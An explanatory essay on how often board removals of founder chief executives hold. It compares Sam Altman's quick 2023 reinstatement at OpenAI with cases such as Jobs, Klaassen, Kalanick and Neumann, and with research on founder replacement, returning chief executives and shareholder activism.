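# How often boards' removals of founder chief executives hold, and how OpenAI compares

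## What it means for a board to remove a founder, and for the removal to hold

A company's board of directors appoints its chief executive and can dismiss that person, even one who founded the company. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who had helped to start the organisation in 2015. OpenAI's parent body was a nonprofit without shareholders, so only the directors could vote a director out. Even so, Altman had his job back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Observers immediately disagreed about how unusual this was. Some saw a familiar Silicon Valley story, in which a company dismisses its visionary founder and comes to regret it. Others thought that founders who lose the top job seldom get it back, and almost never within a week.

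### Who can dismiss whom

OpenAI and many other American companies are legally based in Delaware. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the directors manage the business or direct those who do. The next section of the code lets the bylaws or the board decide how officers, including the chief executive, are chosen and how long they serve. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, normally without having to show cause. If the board has staggered terms, however, shareholders usually do need cause, and if one class of shares elects its own director, only that class votes on removing that director without cause. Directors cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 case in which a court struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a board, because it conflicted with the shareholders' right to remove directors.

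Shareholders who want to reverse a dismissal therefore have to change the board, which can then reappoint the old chief executive. A founder who controls a majority of the votes can change the board alone. Because boards know this, they probably seldom try to dismiss such founders, and the recorded cases probably lean towards founders who had already lost control of the votes.

A founder can hold most of a company's votes without owning most of its shares if the company has dual-class shares, two kinds of stock with different numbers of votes. Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder owns 10 million with ten votes each, and the public owns 90 million with one vote each. The founder then has 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53 per cent, while owning a tenth of the equity. If every share had one vote, the founder would have 10 per cent of the votes, and the public could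 elect a whole board over the founder's objection. Even with dual-class shares, the founder would lose the majority by selling 2 million shares if those became one-vote shares on sale, which is a common provision. The founder would then have 80 million of 172 million votes, or 47 per cent.

For a founder at risk of removal, voting control means having enough votes to elect or replace the directors. A majority on general shareholder matters does not by itself provide that. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the founders of the AI company Anthropic keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on such matters, while an independent trust has the authority to appoint most of the board.

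A founder who holds most of the votes can still give up control of the board by contract. Eldon Klaassen started Allegro Development, a Dallas maker of software for energy trading, in 1984. Two investment firms bought stakes for $40 million in 2007 and 2008, and Klaassen still held most of the votes afterwards. On 1 November 2012 the other four directors replaced him as chief executive with one of themselves, Raymond Hood. Laster (2013), the judge who tried the dispute, explained in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* that Klaassen's votes had not protected him because he had agreed, in return for the investment, to use them to keep a fixed allocation of board seats. One seat went to the chief executive, two went to outsiders whom the chief executive would nominate and the investors approve, and others went to the investors, who had filled two of theirs. Hood and the other outsider,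 both nominated by Klaassen, therefore held the deciding votes.

For some weeks Klaassen helped Hood settle in and negotiated a consulting contract for himself. In June 2013, seven months after his dismissal, he used his votes to try to remove Hood and the other outsider from the board, and went to court. Laster ruled that Klaassen had waited too long and had acted too much like someone who accepted the decision. His votes did remove the other outsider and fill a vacant seat, but Hood remained a director and chief executive. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling on the removal in 2014, so a founder who cooperates at first and delays a challenge may lose the chance to contest a dismissal. According to *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, the court also held that directors need not give warning of a dismissal if they carry it out at a regular board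 meeting.

### A board with no shareholders above it

Altman had no shareholder votes to sign away. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*, pointed out that he owned no stake in OpenAI, which is unusual for a technology founder. A stake would not have given him votes over the parent body anyway, because the founding papers attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities, rule out any capital stock. In place of shareholders, the bylaws of January 2016 have "members", who are the directors then in office. Only they could elect or remove a director. The board could dismiss officers without giving a cause.

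Most boards represent investors. OpenAI's had a duty to humanity at large and was "answerable only to itself", as The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023) put it. In November 2023 it had six members, including Altman, so four votes were enough to remove him. But under the same rules, short of a lawsuit, he could lawfully return only if the four people who had just dismissed him reappointed him or gave their seats to others who would. Anyone who wanted him back had to put pressure on those four by some means other than a shareholder vote.

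OpenAI changed these arrangements in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints every director of the for-profit OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26 per cent of the equity when the change took effect. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, attributes this power to a special "Class N" share, which would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake. Not For Private Gain, a campaign coalition, concludes from the new documents in its *November update* that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but that others can also remove them.

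Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive also takes more votes than it used to. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against Altman. Schizer says the bylaws now require the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit board used to be enough. The new threshold would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted to remove him.

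### Removal, reinstatement and later return

It is fairly clear who may legally dismiss a founder, but whether a dismissal lasted is harder to determine, so the terms need defining before anyone counts cases. A founder chief executive is someone who helped start an organisation and runs it. A removal happens when the founder loses the top job through a board vote, or through a resignation that directors or investors forced. The removal holds if the founder has not regained the top job by the date of counting.

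Founders who regain the job do so through either a reinstatement or a later return. In a reinstatement, the organisation reverses the removal, usually within days or weeks, and the founder comes back to much the same company. In a later return, the founder is appointed again, usually years afterwards, when the business and often the board have changed. Altman was reinstated. Jack Dorsey's return to Twitter was of the later kind. The board dismissed him in 2008 and he came back in 2015, according to Michigan Public's *With his sudden return to OpenAI* (2023), a report from the American broadcaster NPR. The same report includes Michael Dell, who stepped down from his computer company in 2004 and returned three years later at the board's request. By that account nobody had removed him, so he counts as a returning founder but not as a case of failed removal.

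The definition has to include forced resignations because companies can present a dismissal as a voluntary departure. OpenAI (2023) headed its announcement "OpenAI announces leadership transition", wrote that Altman "will depart as CEO", and disclosed only in the third paragraph that the board no longer had confidence in him. At Allegro, Hood encouraged Klaassen to write his own script for the change, hoping they could present it as a natural step for a founder who wanted to be more of a visionary and less of a manager. Had Klaassen agreed and stayed quiet, an outsider reading the press release would have had no reason to record a dismissal. Any count based on public statements will therefore miss some removals and depend on someone's judgement about which resignations were voluntary.

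Accounts of the most famous case, Steve Jobs's departure from Apple in 1985, also differ on whether he was fired or quit. The Economist's *The many contradictions of Sam Altman* (2023) says Apple fired him. Lichtenberg and Ivanova write that the board sided against Jobs and that he quit at once, adding that others say Apple fired him. Deccan Herald's *The long shadow of Steve Jobs looms over the turmoil at OpenAI* says the board "marginalized" him and he left. The comparisons with Altman also mostly overlook that Apple's chief executive in 1985 was John Sculley. Lichtenberg and Ivanova call the two men co-chief executives, but Jobs did not hold that title, so on a strict reading he was not a founder chief executive when he lost his position.

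Whether a removal seems to have held also depends on when it is judged. The Deccan Herald essay, from the Monday after Altman's dismissal, reported that the attempt to reinstate him had apparently failed and that he was bound for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. A list of removals drawn up that day would have counted his as one that held, and by Wednesday it would have been wrong. Jobs's departure from Apple looked permanent for more than a decade, until 1997, and Dorsey's from Twitter looked permanent in 2014.

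Recently removed founders have had less time to return, which biases comparisons with older cases. A founder who lost the job in 2024 has had less than three years to come back, and nobody can yet tell whether that removal will hold for as long as Jobs's did. A fairer comparison uses a fixed period, such as a month or ten years, and measures the share of founders who returned within it, leaving out anyone removed too recently for the full period to have passed. A removal can also hold simply because the company closed or a buyer absorbed it, leaving no top job to regain.

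### Which past cases count

Calling Altman's return typical or unusual means comparing it with a group of past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that ended a given way. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether the 8.10 train will be late. Of the last 200 trains on the line, 20 were late, a base rate of 10 per cent. But it is snowing, and of the 15 trains that ran in snow, 9 were late, or 60 per cent. The second figure is probably the better guide, although it rests on far fewer trains. If the commuter counted only snowy Mondays in January, there might be a single train, which was on time, and one train is too few to be informative. Altman's case presents the same choice between a broad class of founders who differ from him in many ways and a narrow class with very few people in it.

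In November 2023 most commentators compared Altman's dismissal to a single case, Apple's removal of Steve Jobs. Ron Conway, a well-known early investor in start-ups, called the dismissal "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985". The journalist Ashlee Vance thought it was like Apple firing Jobs, except that OpenAI had done it after its equivalent of the iPhone was already a hit. Both remarks appear in Lichtenberg and Ivanova's article, which came out the day after the dismissal. Altman was still out at that point, so Conway and Vance were comparing the founder's stature and the size of the supposed blunder, not predicting that he would return. The Deccan Herald essay drew the same parallel even while reporting that Altman would not return.

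After Altman returned, The Economist's Schumpeter column on business widened the class to four: Jobs, Dorsey, Altman and Elon Musk, whose co-founders ousted him in 2000 from X.com, the firm that became PayPal. The column proposed a "Burning Man" theory of technology, named after the desert festival where the crowd burns a giant effigy. In this theory, the people around a visionary periodically come close to destroying what that person hoped to build. Three of the four got their old company back, but the column did not claim that this is typical, and its list cannot show that it is. The four are among the best-known people in the industry and came to mind because of what they did later, so a founder who lost the job in 1998 and was never heard of again could not have made the list.

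The Michigan Public report states most plainly the opposing view, that Altman was an exception. It describes dismissed chief executives who return as a "small but prominent genre" and notes that they usually return after several years, whereas Altman was gone for a few days. Kalin Kolev, a business professor who studies such returns, told NPR before the reinstatement that nothing significant had changed at OpenAI in so short a time. This seems right about timing, and the comparison with Jobs is weak because he was away for twelve years, during which Apple declined and he built another company. But the unusual speed of Altman's return doesn't show that founders rarely return, which would need separate evidence.

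The same report notes that founders make up an outsize share of the chief executives who come back, which could mislead in the other direction. That share does not show how many founders tried or wished to return. Suppose boards remove 1,000 founders and 5,000 other chief executives, and 20 of the founders and 10 of the others eventually regain the job. Founders would be two thirds of those who came back, but 98 per cent of the removed founders would still have stayed out. The press comparisons omit the total number of founders removed, which is 1,000 in this example and includes those who have been forgotten.

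## What large samples show about how often founders are replaced and return

Business researchers have studied thousands of founders, mostly to learn how often someone else takes over a founder's job and whether the company does better afterwards. They count founders as "replaced" whether they hand over willingly or the board forces them out. The replacement rate therefore overstates how often boards remove founders, and it doesn't show how many removed founders come back, which is the question Altman's case raises.

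### How often founders lose the top job

Noam Wasserman, a Harvard Business School professor, spent a decade building a database on more than 10,000 start-ups. He said in an interview in *The Hypergrowth Conundrum* (Voyles, 2013) that 52 per cent of the founder chief executives in the data had lost the post by the time their companies raised a third round of outside money. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the board had replaced a founder who had not volunteered to step down. Together, these figures imply that boards had dismissed a little under 39 per cent of the founder chief executives whose companies got that far.

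That is a high rate of removal, but it covers only start-ups that raised three rounds of funding. These companies had survived for some time and had repeatedly sold shares, usually along with board seats. The rate excludes founders whose companies failed early or never took outside money.

Wasserman had already found that success can make founders more likely to be replaced. *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003) covers 202 internet companies and uses event-history analysis, which follows each company through time and estimates how the chance of an event changes after a milestone. The chance of replacement rose sharply when the company finished developing its product, and again when it raised money. In the later interview, Wasserman explained that once the product exists, the chief executive has to build and coordinate departments that a technical founder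 may never have worked in, and by then investors who doubt the founder have the votes to replace them.

Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found a much lower figure in a broader group. They studied 11,929 start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008 and backed by venture capital, which is money from funds that buy stakes in young companies. About 15 per cent of them, or nearly 1,800 companies, replaced at least one founder.

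The gap between 52 and 15 per cent comes largely from who is in the sample. Ewens and Marx included the many venture-backed companies that closed before anyone had reason to replace the founder. They also counted founders in other executive posts, so the share of companies that replaced a founder chief executive must be below 15 per cent. Some undercounting is also possible, because the commercial database they started from was missing many founders. They added 5,250 by hand, as they describe in the *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"*.

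Ewens and Marx traced the careers of 1,322 replaced founders, mostly through LinkedIn, and found that 507 (38 per cent) had stayed at their companies, typically for at least another year. Those who stayed were more likely to hold a PhD than those who left (18.5 per cent against 11.6) and less likely to hold an MBA. Companies may have been moving scientists and engineers back to technical work. Some founders probably resented the change as a demotion and others found it a relief, but the data don't show which.

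The pattern looks different outside venture capital. In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, Chen and Thompson studied 4,172 Danish start-ups, each created by a single founder in 1999 or 2000. Replacement was most likely at the worst and the best performers. They explain this as a mismatch between the founder and the business. An able founder with a poor business hands it to a less able manager, and a less able founder with an excellent business gives way to a better one. The first case is hardly a removal, since the founder has good reasons to leave.

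### Whether the company does better without the founder

How a company fares after a founder leaves probably affects whether the removal holds, because directors have little reason to invite someone back to a company that is thriving. Simple comparisons make replacement look bad. In Denmark, Chen and Thompson found that firms that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, although those that survived grew considerably faster. Among the American start-ups, Ewens and Marx report in their appendix that companies that replaced a founder were 6.3 percentage points less likely than the others to achieve a stock-market flotation or an attractive sale, after allowing for differences in industry, age, money raised and several other factors.

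But boards do not choose at random which founders to replace. Suppose there are 100 healthy start-ups and 100 troubled ones, and that a new chief executive raises any company's chance of success by 10 percentage points, from 40 to 50 per cent at healthy companies and from 5 to 15 per cent at troubled ones. If boards replace 10 founders at healthy companies and 50 at troubled ones, about 21 per cent of the 60 companies with a new chief executive succeed, compared with about 27 per cent of the 140 that kept their founder. Replacement looks harmful in this comparison, even though it raised each company's chance of success, because most of the companies that replaced their founder were already in trouble.

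Ewens and Marx needed something that changed how often founders were replaced but didn't depend on how well their companies were doing. They used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, contracts that stop employees from joining a rival for a time after they leave. Between 1995 and 2016, fourteen states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. State legislatures and courts made the changes without regard to whether any particular start-up was in trouble. Where enforcement became stricter, experienced executives at established companies were less free to move, so investors had fewer people to bring in and founders were more likely to keep their jobs. Where enforcement became looser, the opposite happened.

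The method, called instrumental variables, compares two changes. Suppose a state tightens its law, and the share of start-ups that replace a founder falls from 20 to 15 per cent, while the share that succeed, through a flotation or good sale, falls from 20 to 18 per cent. Neither share changes in other states. The state then has five fewer replacements and two fewer successes per hundred start-ups. If the law affected success only by preventing replacements, then replacing a founder raises a company's chance of success by two divided by five, or 40 percentage points. The calculation uses only the replacements that the law allowed or prevented, and ignores those that happened because a company was failing.

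When Ewens and Marx estimated the effect this way, it changed from negative to positive. In one version in the appendix, the loss of 6.3 points became a gain of 42. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The margin of error on the 42-point estimate runs from roughly 11 to 73 points, and a version that compares companies backed by the same investor gives 90 points, which is too large to take literally. The link between the law and replacement in that version is also weaker than statisticians normally want for this method.

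Non-compete rules also affect whether a start-up can hire engineers and keep its own, so changing them might alter its prospects whoever is in charge. Ewens and Marx checked whether the legal changes affected the total number of flotations and acquisitions in a state and found no clear effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. They also disclosed that Ewens was an adviser to and investor in Correlation Ventures, the investment firm that supplied the database. Their conclusion has some support from a separate study of start-ups with prominent investors, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016), which also found that replacing the chief executive helped.

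Even if the result is correct, it applies only to companies where the decision depended on whether a suitable outsider was available. It is of little use for understanding a board that dismisses a founder because it no longer trusts that person, as OpenAI's directors said of Altman. Such a board would presumably have acted however hard it was to hire a replacement.

Researchers have also studied what happens when founders die. Early deaths are useful to study because they are mostly unrelated to how the business is doing. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021), in *Founding Teams and Startup Performance*, matched each of roughly 25,000 American start-ups that had lost a member of the founding team to a premature death with a very similar start-up that had lost nobody. Relative to their matches, the companies that had lost someone saw employment fall by about 16 per cent, revenue by 35 per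 cent and revenue per worker by 22 per cent. They were also less likely to survive, and the damage lasted at least ten years.

"Founding team" here includes anyone on the payroll in the first year, so these averages cover many people who were not founders. Losing a founder did about twice as much harm as losing an early employee. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied only entrepreneurs, nearly 1,500 of whom had died. They found that sales at the larger start-ups fell by about 60 per cent on average after the entrepreneur's death.

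Companies suffer greatly when a founder dies, yet replacing a founder seems to help. Both can be true because founders die more or less at random, whereas investors choose whom to replace and when. The average founder can be very valuable even if the founders whom investors replace are less valuable than their successors.

The companies also differ. Choi and colleagues covered ordinary American businesses with employees, few of them venture-backed, and a small firm's customers and know-how may depend on one person. Some of the gap may also arise because a board can line up a successor, while a death gives no time to plan. But Becker and Hvide attribute the harm more to the loss of what was special about the entrepreneur than to the disruption of changing leaders. Ewens and Marx found that replacement appeared to do more good when the founder left altogether, so the gap isn't explained by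 replaced founders staying to help.

How staff respond to losing a founder bears directly on whether a removal will hold. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a recent working paper from the US Census Bureau, also uses premature deaths and finds that staff turnover rises significantly after a founder goes. The effect is stronger in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. However, the paper measures individual departures after a death, not how often staff join together to demand a founder's return.

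### Telling a dismissal from a resignation

Wasserman asked who had made the decision, but most large databases record only that a chief executive left and what the company said about it. In *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), the accounting and governance researchers David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts try to go further with a "Push-out Score" from 0 to 10, which estimates how likely it is that the company forced the person out. They applied it to 1,399 departures between 2017 and 2021 from companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest companies on the American stock market.

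The research firm exechange calculates the score by checking for nine warning signs, including short notice, a short time in the job, a poor share price, no clear reason for leaving and trouble over the succession. Each sign adds a point, and an open dismissal scores 10. Board Agenda, a governance magazine, reported in April 2022 that 29 per cent of the departures scored 8 or more and were probably forced, while 23 per cent scored 2 or less and were probably voluntary. The other 48 per cent scored in between. The estimated share of forced departures is therefore 29 per cent if only the clear cases are counted, and 77 per cent if all the doubtful ones are included.

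The official wording is only a limited guide to whether a chief executive was forced out. Board Agenda reports high scores for about a tenth of the chief executives who had "retired", 41 per cent of those who had "stepped down" and 56 per cent of those who had "resigned". In August 2024, Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down", but a regulatory filing the next day described his departure as a termination by the company "without cause".

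The score is a set of informed guesses, and a low share price counts toward it, so struggling companies were bound to score higher. Larcker and colleagues removed share price from the score and still found that high scores went with poor share performance before the departure, which suggests that the score detects real pressure. It may work less well for founders, because a short tenure adds a point. A founder forced out after twenty years cannot get that point, and so may score lower than a recent hire forced out in the same way.

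Newer figures suggest that forced departures have become more common. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) covers 2,705 departures over nine years and classes about 33 per cent as forced. The share was 18.7 per cent in 2017, peaked at 41.6 per cent in 2024 and was 39.8 per cent in 2025. The firm sells research on executive departures and uses its own formula, so the trend is more reliable than the exact level. The published results do not separate founders from hired managers, so they cannot be used to update Wasserman's figure.

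Boards that force someone out often have no permanent successor ready. Companies appointed a temporary leader after 22 per cent of all 1,399 departures, but among the high-scoring departures, temporary and permanent successors were about equally common. A temporary leader has a weaker claim to the job than a permanent successor with a contract, so removals followed by a temporary appointment are probably easier to undo.

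### How many come back

No study appears to have counted how many of a large group of removed founders were reinstated, or how many returned years later. The study people usually cite starts instead with chief executives who came back.

Researchers at the University of North Carolina examined 6,429 chief executives who led companies in the S&P 1500, another index of American listed companies, between 1992 and 2017. They found 167 "boomerang" chief executives, who left the post and later returned to it. *Boomerang CEOs*, their article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that founders were 4 per cent of all the chief executives but 44 per cent of those who returned.

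About 73 founders returned (44 per cent of 167), out of about 257 founders in all (4 per cent of 6,429). This suggests that some 28 per cent of founders came back, against roughly 1.5 per cent of everyone else, so founders at large listed companies return far more often than hired managers. The 28 per cent is a share of all founders, not just those who were removed, so it is not the chance that a removed founder gets the job back.

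The 257 include founders who had never left, and a rate of return would have to exclude them. The 73 include founders who had left voluntarily, such as Michael Dell. Some of the 167 had barely left, since the researchers also counted people who went from chief executive to co-chief executive and back at the same company (Derousseau 2020, *OK Boomerang*). As in the press comparisons, the total number of removed founders is missing, and so is the number of the 73 who had been forced out. If 10 of them had been, the rate of return after a forced exit would be 25 per cent if there were 40 removals in all, and 2.5 per cent if there were 400.

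Wasserman's figures cannot supply the missing total either, because they cover removals at start-ups raising private money, while the boomerang study counted returns at companies large enough for a stock-market index. A founder whom investors dismissed from a start-up that later closed could be counted among the removals but could never appear among the returns.

Newer data give a rough ceiling on how often ousted chief executives in general return. Fortune's *Why boomerang CEOs aren't the worst option, according to new data* (2023) cites a count by the data firm Insightia, which found that 35 companies in the Russell 3000 had reappointed a former chief executive since 2018, or a little under seven a year. Companies in the same index forced out about 99 chief executives a year, according to exechange. If both numbers stay fairly steady, there are about seven returns for every hundred forced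 exits. The true return rate for all ousted chief executives is probably well below 7 per cent, because many of those who returned had not been forced out. Stephen Hemsley, for example, had retired in 2017 and stayed on the board before the health insurer UnitedHealth brought him back in May 2025, according to Semafor's *Boomerang CEOs are corporate security blankets* (2025).

The same calculation is almost useless for founders. If founders still make up 44 per cent of the chief executives who return, about three come back each year. If they are only 4 per cent of those forced out, companies remove about four a year. The upper limit on the share of removed founders who return would then be over 70 per cent, so the large samples are compatible with removed founders at listed companies returning rarely or fairly often.

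The evidence on how companies perform after a chief executive returns is better. The North Carolina researchers found that annual stock performance was 10.1 per cent lower on average under returning chief executives than under first-time ones. Returning founders did worse than other returning chief executives. Steve Ells, the founder of the restaurant chain Chipotle, resumed sole charge in 2016 during a series of food-safety scandals and gave up the job a year later. Some founders did well, including Ron Shaich, whose second spell at the bakery chain Panera Bread was very successful.

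Fortune disputes that returning leaders cause poor results, because companies tend to call back a former leader when they are already in difficulty. The objection is fair, but the North Carolina researchers had anticipated it. They compared returning chief executives with others hired during a crisis and found that the returners still did worse. Of Insightia's 35 companies, 16 had gained value since the return and 19 had lost it, but this count is a cruder test because it ignores how far each share price moved and what the rest of the market did.

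The researchers' explanation is that the business has usually changed while the former leader was away, and that people who succeeded once tend to repeat what worked. Returning leaders did particularly badly in fast-changing industries. This explanation depends on a long absence, so it gives little reason to expect a founder reinstated after five days to do worse than before.

### Founders who fight their way back

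A removed founder who still owns shares in a listed company can campaign publicly to change its board. *Quasi-Insider Shareholder Activism* (Cohn, Towner and Virani, 2023) covers 280 such campaigns by founders, former executives, and former or current directors from 1995 to the beginning of 2021, although a summary by the consultancy Korn Ferry, *When a Former CEO Turns Activist*, gives the period as 1995 to 2001. Founders took part in 90 of the campaigns and former chief executives in 122.

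Many of the former chief executives who campaigned were trying to reverse their removal, or at least to retaliate for it. Companies had forced out 39.8 per cent of them, about three times the proportion that an older study found among departing chief executives generally. Those who had been forced out also started their campaigns sooner, typically 308 days after leaving. Destiny Media Technologies dismissed its founder, Steven Vestergaard, as chief executive in 2017. Two years later, Vestergaard put forward five candidates, including himself, for all five seats on the board, arguing that the dismissal had been wrongful.

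The campaigns succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time. Cohn and colleagues counted a campaign as a success if the company carried out at least one of its stated aims, although Korn Ferry describes the figure as the share that achieved their main objective. Of the 90 campaigns that sought control of the whole board, 46 (51 per cent) succeeded. Control of the board would usually be enough to reappoint a former chief executive, but a new board may well appoint somebody else, and Cohn and colleagues classified campaigns by what they demanded of the company, not by who was appointed afterwards.

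These odds also come from a group more likely to win than removed insiders in general, because a former insider who sees no hope of winning is unlikely to start an expensive public fight. The many who accepted their removal are therefore missing. Most of the target companies were doing badly and small, with median assets of $138 million, and campaigners with larger shareholdings did better. Altman had no shares to vote, so he could not have run such a campaign.

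More recent campaigns in the United States have succeeded at a similar rate, almost half the time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Issuers see former directors take on activist role* (2024). It records only one success by former insiders in Europe in 2023. François Fornieri, the founder of the Belgian women's health company Mithra, had resigned as a director in June 2022, citing personal reasons. In October 2023, he and other shareholders removed four of Mithra's directors at a special meeting and put another former director, Jacques Platieau, on the board. Such a campaign counts as a success even if the founder never runs the company again.

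## Uber, WeWork and other founders who did not return

Steven Vestergaard and François Fornieri needed other shareholders' support to change the boards of the companies they had founded. A founder who holds most of the votes doesn't need that support, and could in principle undo a dismissal by replacing the directors who voted for it. Yet some founders with that much power have stepped down as chief executive under pressure. The best known, Travis Kalanick of Uber and Adam Neumann of WeWork, never got the job back. In *Ousted*, the law professors Aran and Pollman (2023) try to explain why founders like these leave.

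### Why founders with the votes still go

Aran and Pollman use "ousted" broadly, for founders who had carefully secured control of their companies and then chose to resign under pressure. They draw largely on press reports and company documents to reconstruct what happened at well-known technology companies, including Uber, WeWork, Zenefits, Peloton, Blue Apron and Pinterest.

Aran and Pollman picked these companies because the founder had left, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often a founder with voting control loses the job. An estimate would require a list of all the founders who had such control and ran into serious trouble, including those who stayed. Aran and Pollman accept that some founders keep the job, and describe the frequency of ousting as "difficult to quantify".

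The closest thing to a rate in their article is a 2008 finding by Scott Smart and colleagues. Within five years of going public, 58 per cent of companies with dual-class shares had changed their chief executive, compared with 62 per cent of companies with a single class. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that extra votes protect a chief executive's job less than one might expect, although the figures don't separate founders from hired managers or dismissals from retirements.

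Founders sought extra votes partly because of what had happened to Steve Jobs. In the 1980s and 1990s, investors often controlled a start-up's board after a few rounds of funding and brought in an experienced executive to take the company public. Fewer than half of the start-ups that went public still had a founder in charge. Google's founders kept extra votes when they sold shares to the public in 2004, Mark Zuckerberg did the same at Facebook in 2012, and others followed as investors competed to fund the most promising companies. Dual-class companies made up 3 per cent of American flotations in 2004. From 2017 to 2019, companies with more than one class of share and a founder in control made up 19 per cent. Much of the research on founder replacement covers start-ups founded before this change had gone far, so it may overstate how easily investors could remove the most sought-after founders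 of the 2010s.

Whoever controls the votes can choose the board but can't force anyone to put more money into the company. Venture capital funds invest in stages, so a start-up that spends heavily has to keep raising money from them. If an existing investor declines to join the next round, or won't vouch for the founder, potential new investors take it as a bad sign. Aran and Pollman argue that investors often get more influence this way than from their votes. Start-up boards rarely hold contested votes, and most of the bargaining takes place beforehand.

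Listed companies depend less on a handful of funds, but everyone can see when their share price falls, and the fall also reduces the founder's fortune. A private company can sometimes hide a fall in its value for a while, for instance by giving new investors better contractual protection instead of a lower price.

Aran and Pollman identify several reasons besides money why founders leave: legal trouble, anger among staff and the public, and the founder's own wishes and circumstances. These tend to arrive together. For example, a regulator's inquiry becomes news, which makes hiring harder, and investors start to doubt the company's prospects. It is therefore hard to tell which pressure mattered most in a given case. Hindsight can also mislead, because anyone looking for the causes of a resignation will usually find several, and founders who kept their jobs may have faced the same ones.

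Founders can also be better off financially by leaving. Most have the bulk of their wealth in the company, and a fight over the job could make it worth much less even if they win. A founder whose votes could block a rescue or a sale can ask a high price for leaving without a fight.

### Uber

Kalanick co-founded Uber, the ride-hailing company, and ran it through years of rapid growth and frequent conflict with regulators. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and how it handled her complaints. Days later Waymo, the self-driving car business owned by Google's parent company, sued Uber, alleging it had stolen trade secrets. In March the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to evade law enforcement.

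In June 2017 a group of investors with about 40 per cent of the votes called on Kalanick to resign, and he did, although they didn't have enough votes to force him out. Aran and Pollman write that Kalanick held most of the voting power, although he owned only about 10 per cent of Uber's shares, so his majority probably included allies' votes. He could also appoint more directors, because a year earlier Benchmark, a venture capital firm and one of Uber's first investors, had approved his proposal to add three board seats and let him fill them.

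On paper, Kalanick could have refused to resign. Aran and Pollman think that combined pressure from regulators and investors made resigning more attractive than a court battle that might have endangered the company. That is plausible, but he may also have expected his absence to be short. Over the summer, reporters heard that he was likening himself to Steve Jobs and planning a return. In August, his co-founder, Garrett Camp, told staff that Kalanick would not return as chief executive.

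Kalanick was still a director and still had his say over the three extra seats, so he might have been able to return. Benchmark tried to block his return by suing in Delaware on 10 August 2017 to remove him from the board, alleging that he had hidden a number of misdeeds when he asked for the power to name directors. The things he had failed to disclose, it said, included the Greyball program and a possible legal fight with Waymo. Silicon Valley investors very rarely sue a founder, perhaps because other founders might then avoid their money.

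The two sides settled as part of a much larger deal, in which a group led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought into Uber. Kalanick sold the group nearly a third of his shares, Benchmark dropped the lawsuit, and Uber enlarged its board from 11 directors to 17. Three seats therefore fell from 27 per cent of the board to 18 per cent. The deal also limited the voting power of early shareholders, so Benchmark lost some influence too. When the purchase closed in January 2018, SoftBank became the largest shareholder, with 15 per cent.

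Uber went public in May 2019, and Kalanick left the board that December, after selling the last of his shares. By then his removal was much harder to undo than in June 2017, when he had a board seat, the right to fill others and probably enough friendly votes to win a contest. Over those two and a half years, he gave up these advantages in return for money and a settlement.

### WeWork and the founder's own debts

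WeWork leased office buildings, refitted them and rented out the space to other businesses. Neumann, its co-founder and chief executive, held shares with 20 votes each, which gave him a majority of the votes. In 2019 the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Prospective investors objected to its valuation, business model and culture, and to Neumann's power over it. Private investors had valued WeWork at $47 billion, but by mid-September the press was reporting that it might go public at less than $15 billion. The company halved Neumann's votes to 10 per share, but this did not satisfy investors, and it shelved the sale.

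WeWork had been counting on that money. It was running short of cash, and the terms of its existing debts restricted how it could raise more. On 24 September 2019 Neumann stepped down as chief executive and gave up his majority of the votes. He voted for his own removal, citing investors' concerns.

Neumann also had large personal debts. According to Aran and Pollman, his credit lines with JPMorgan and other big banks ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, secured mainly by his WeWork shares. This kind of borrowing became common among founders in the 2010s. It lets them spend part of their fortune without selling shares, which would mean losing votes and future gains and paying tax.

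Borrowing against shares becomes dangerous when they lose value. Suppose a founder pledges shares worth $100 million for a $40 million loan, and the bank requires the shares to be worth at least twice the debt. If the shares fall by half, to $50 million, they support a loan of only $25 million. The bank then makes a margin call, a demand to restore the balance. The founder can repay $15 million in cash or pledge another $30 million of shares. A founder who can do neither must sell $30 million of the pledged shares to cut the loan to $10 million. That leaves two fifths of the pledged shares, and the sale may push the price down further and prompt another call. Voting control doesn't protect the founder, because the bank's claim is against the founder personally.

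WeWork's shares did not trade on an exchange, so they had no daily price that could trigger a margin call. But a much lower valuation would still have put Neumann under pressure to hand over more shares, cash or some of the property he had bought.

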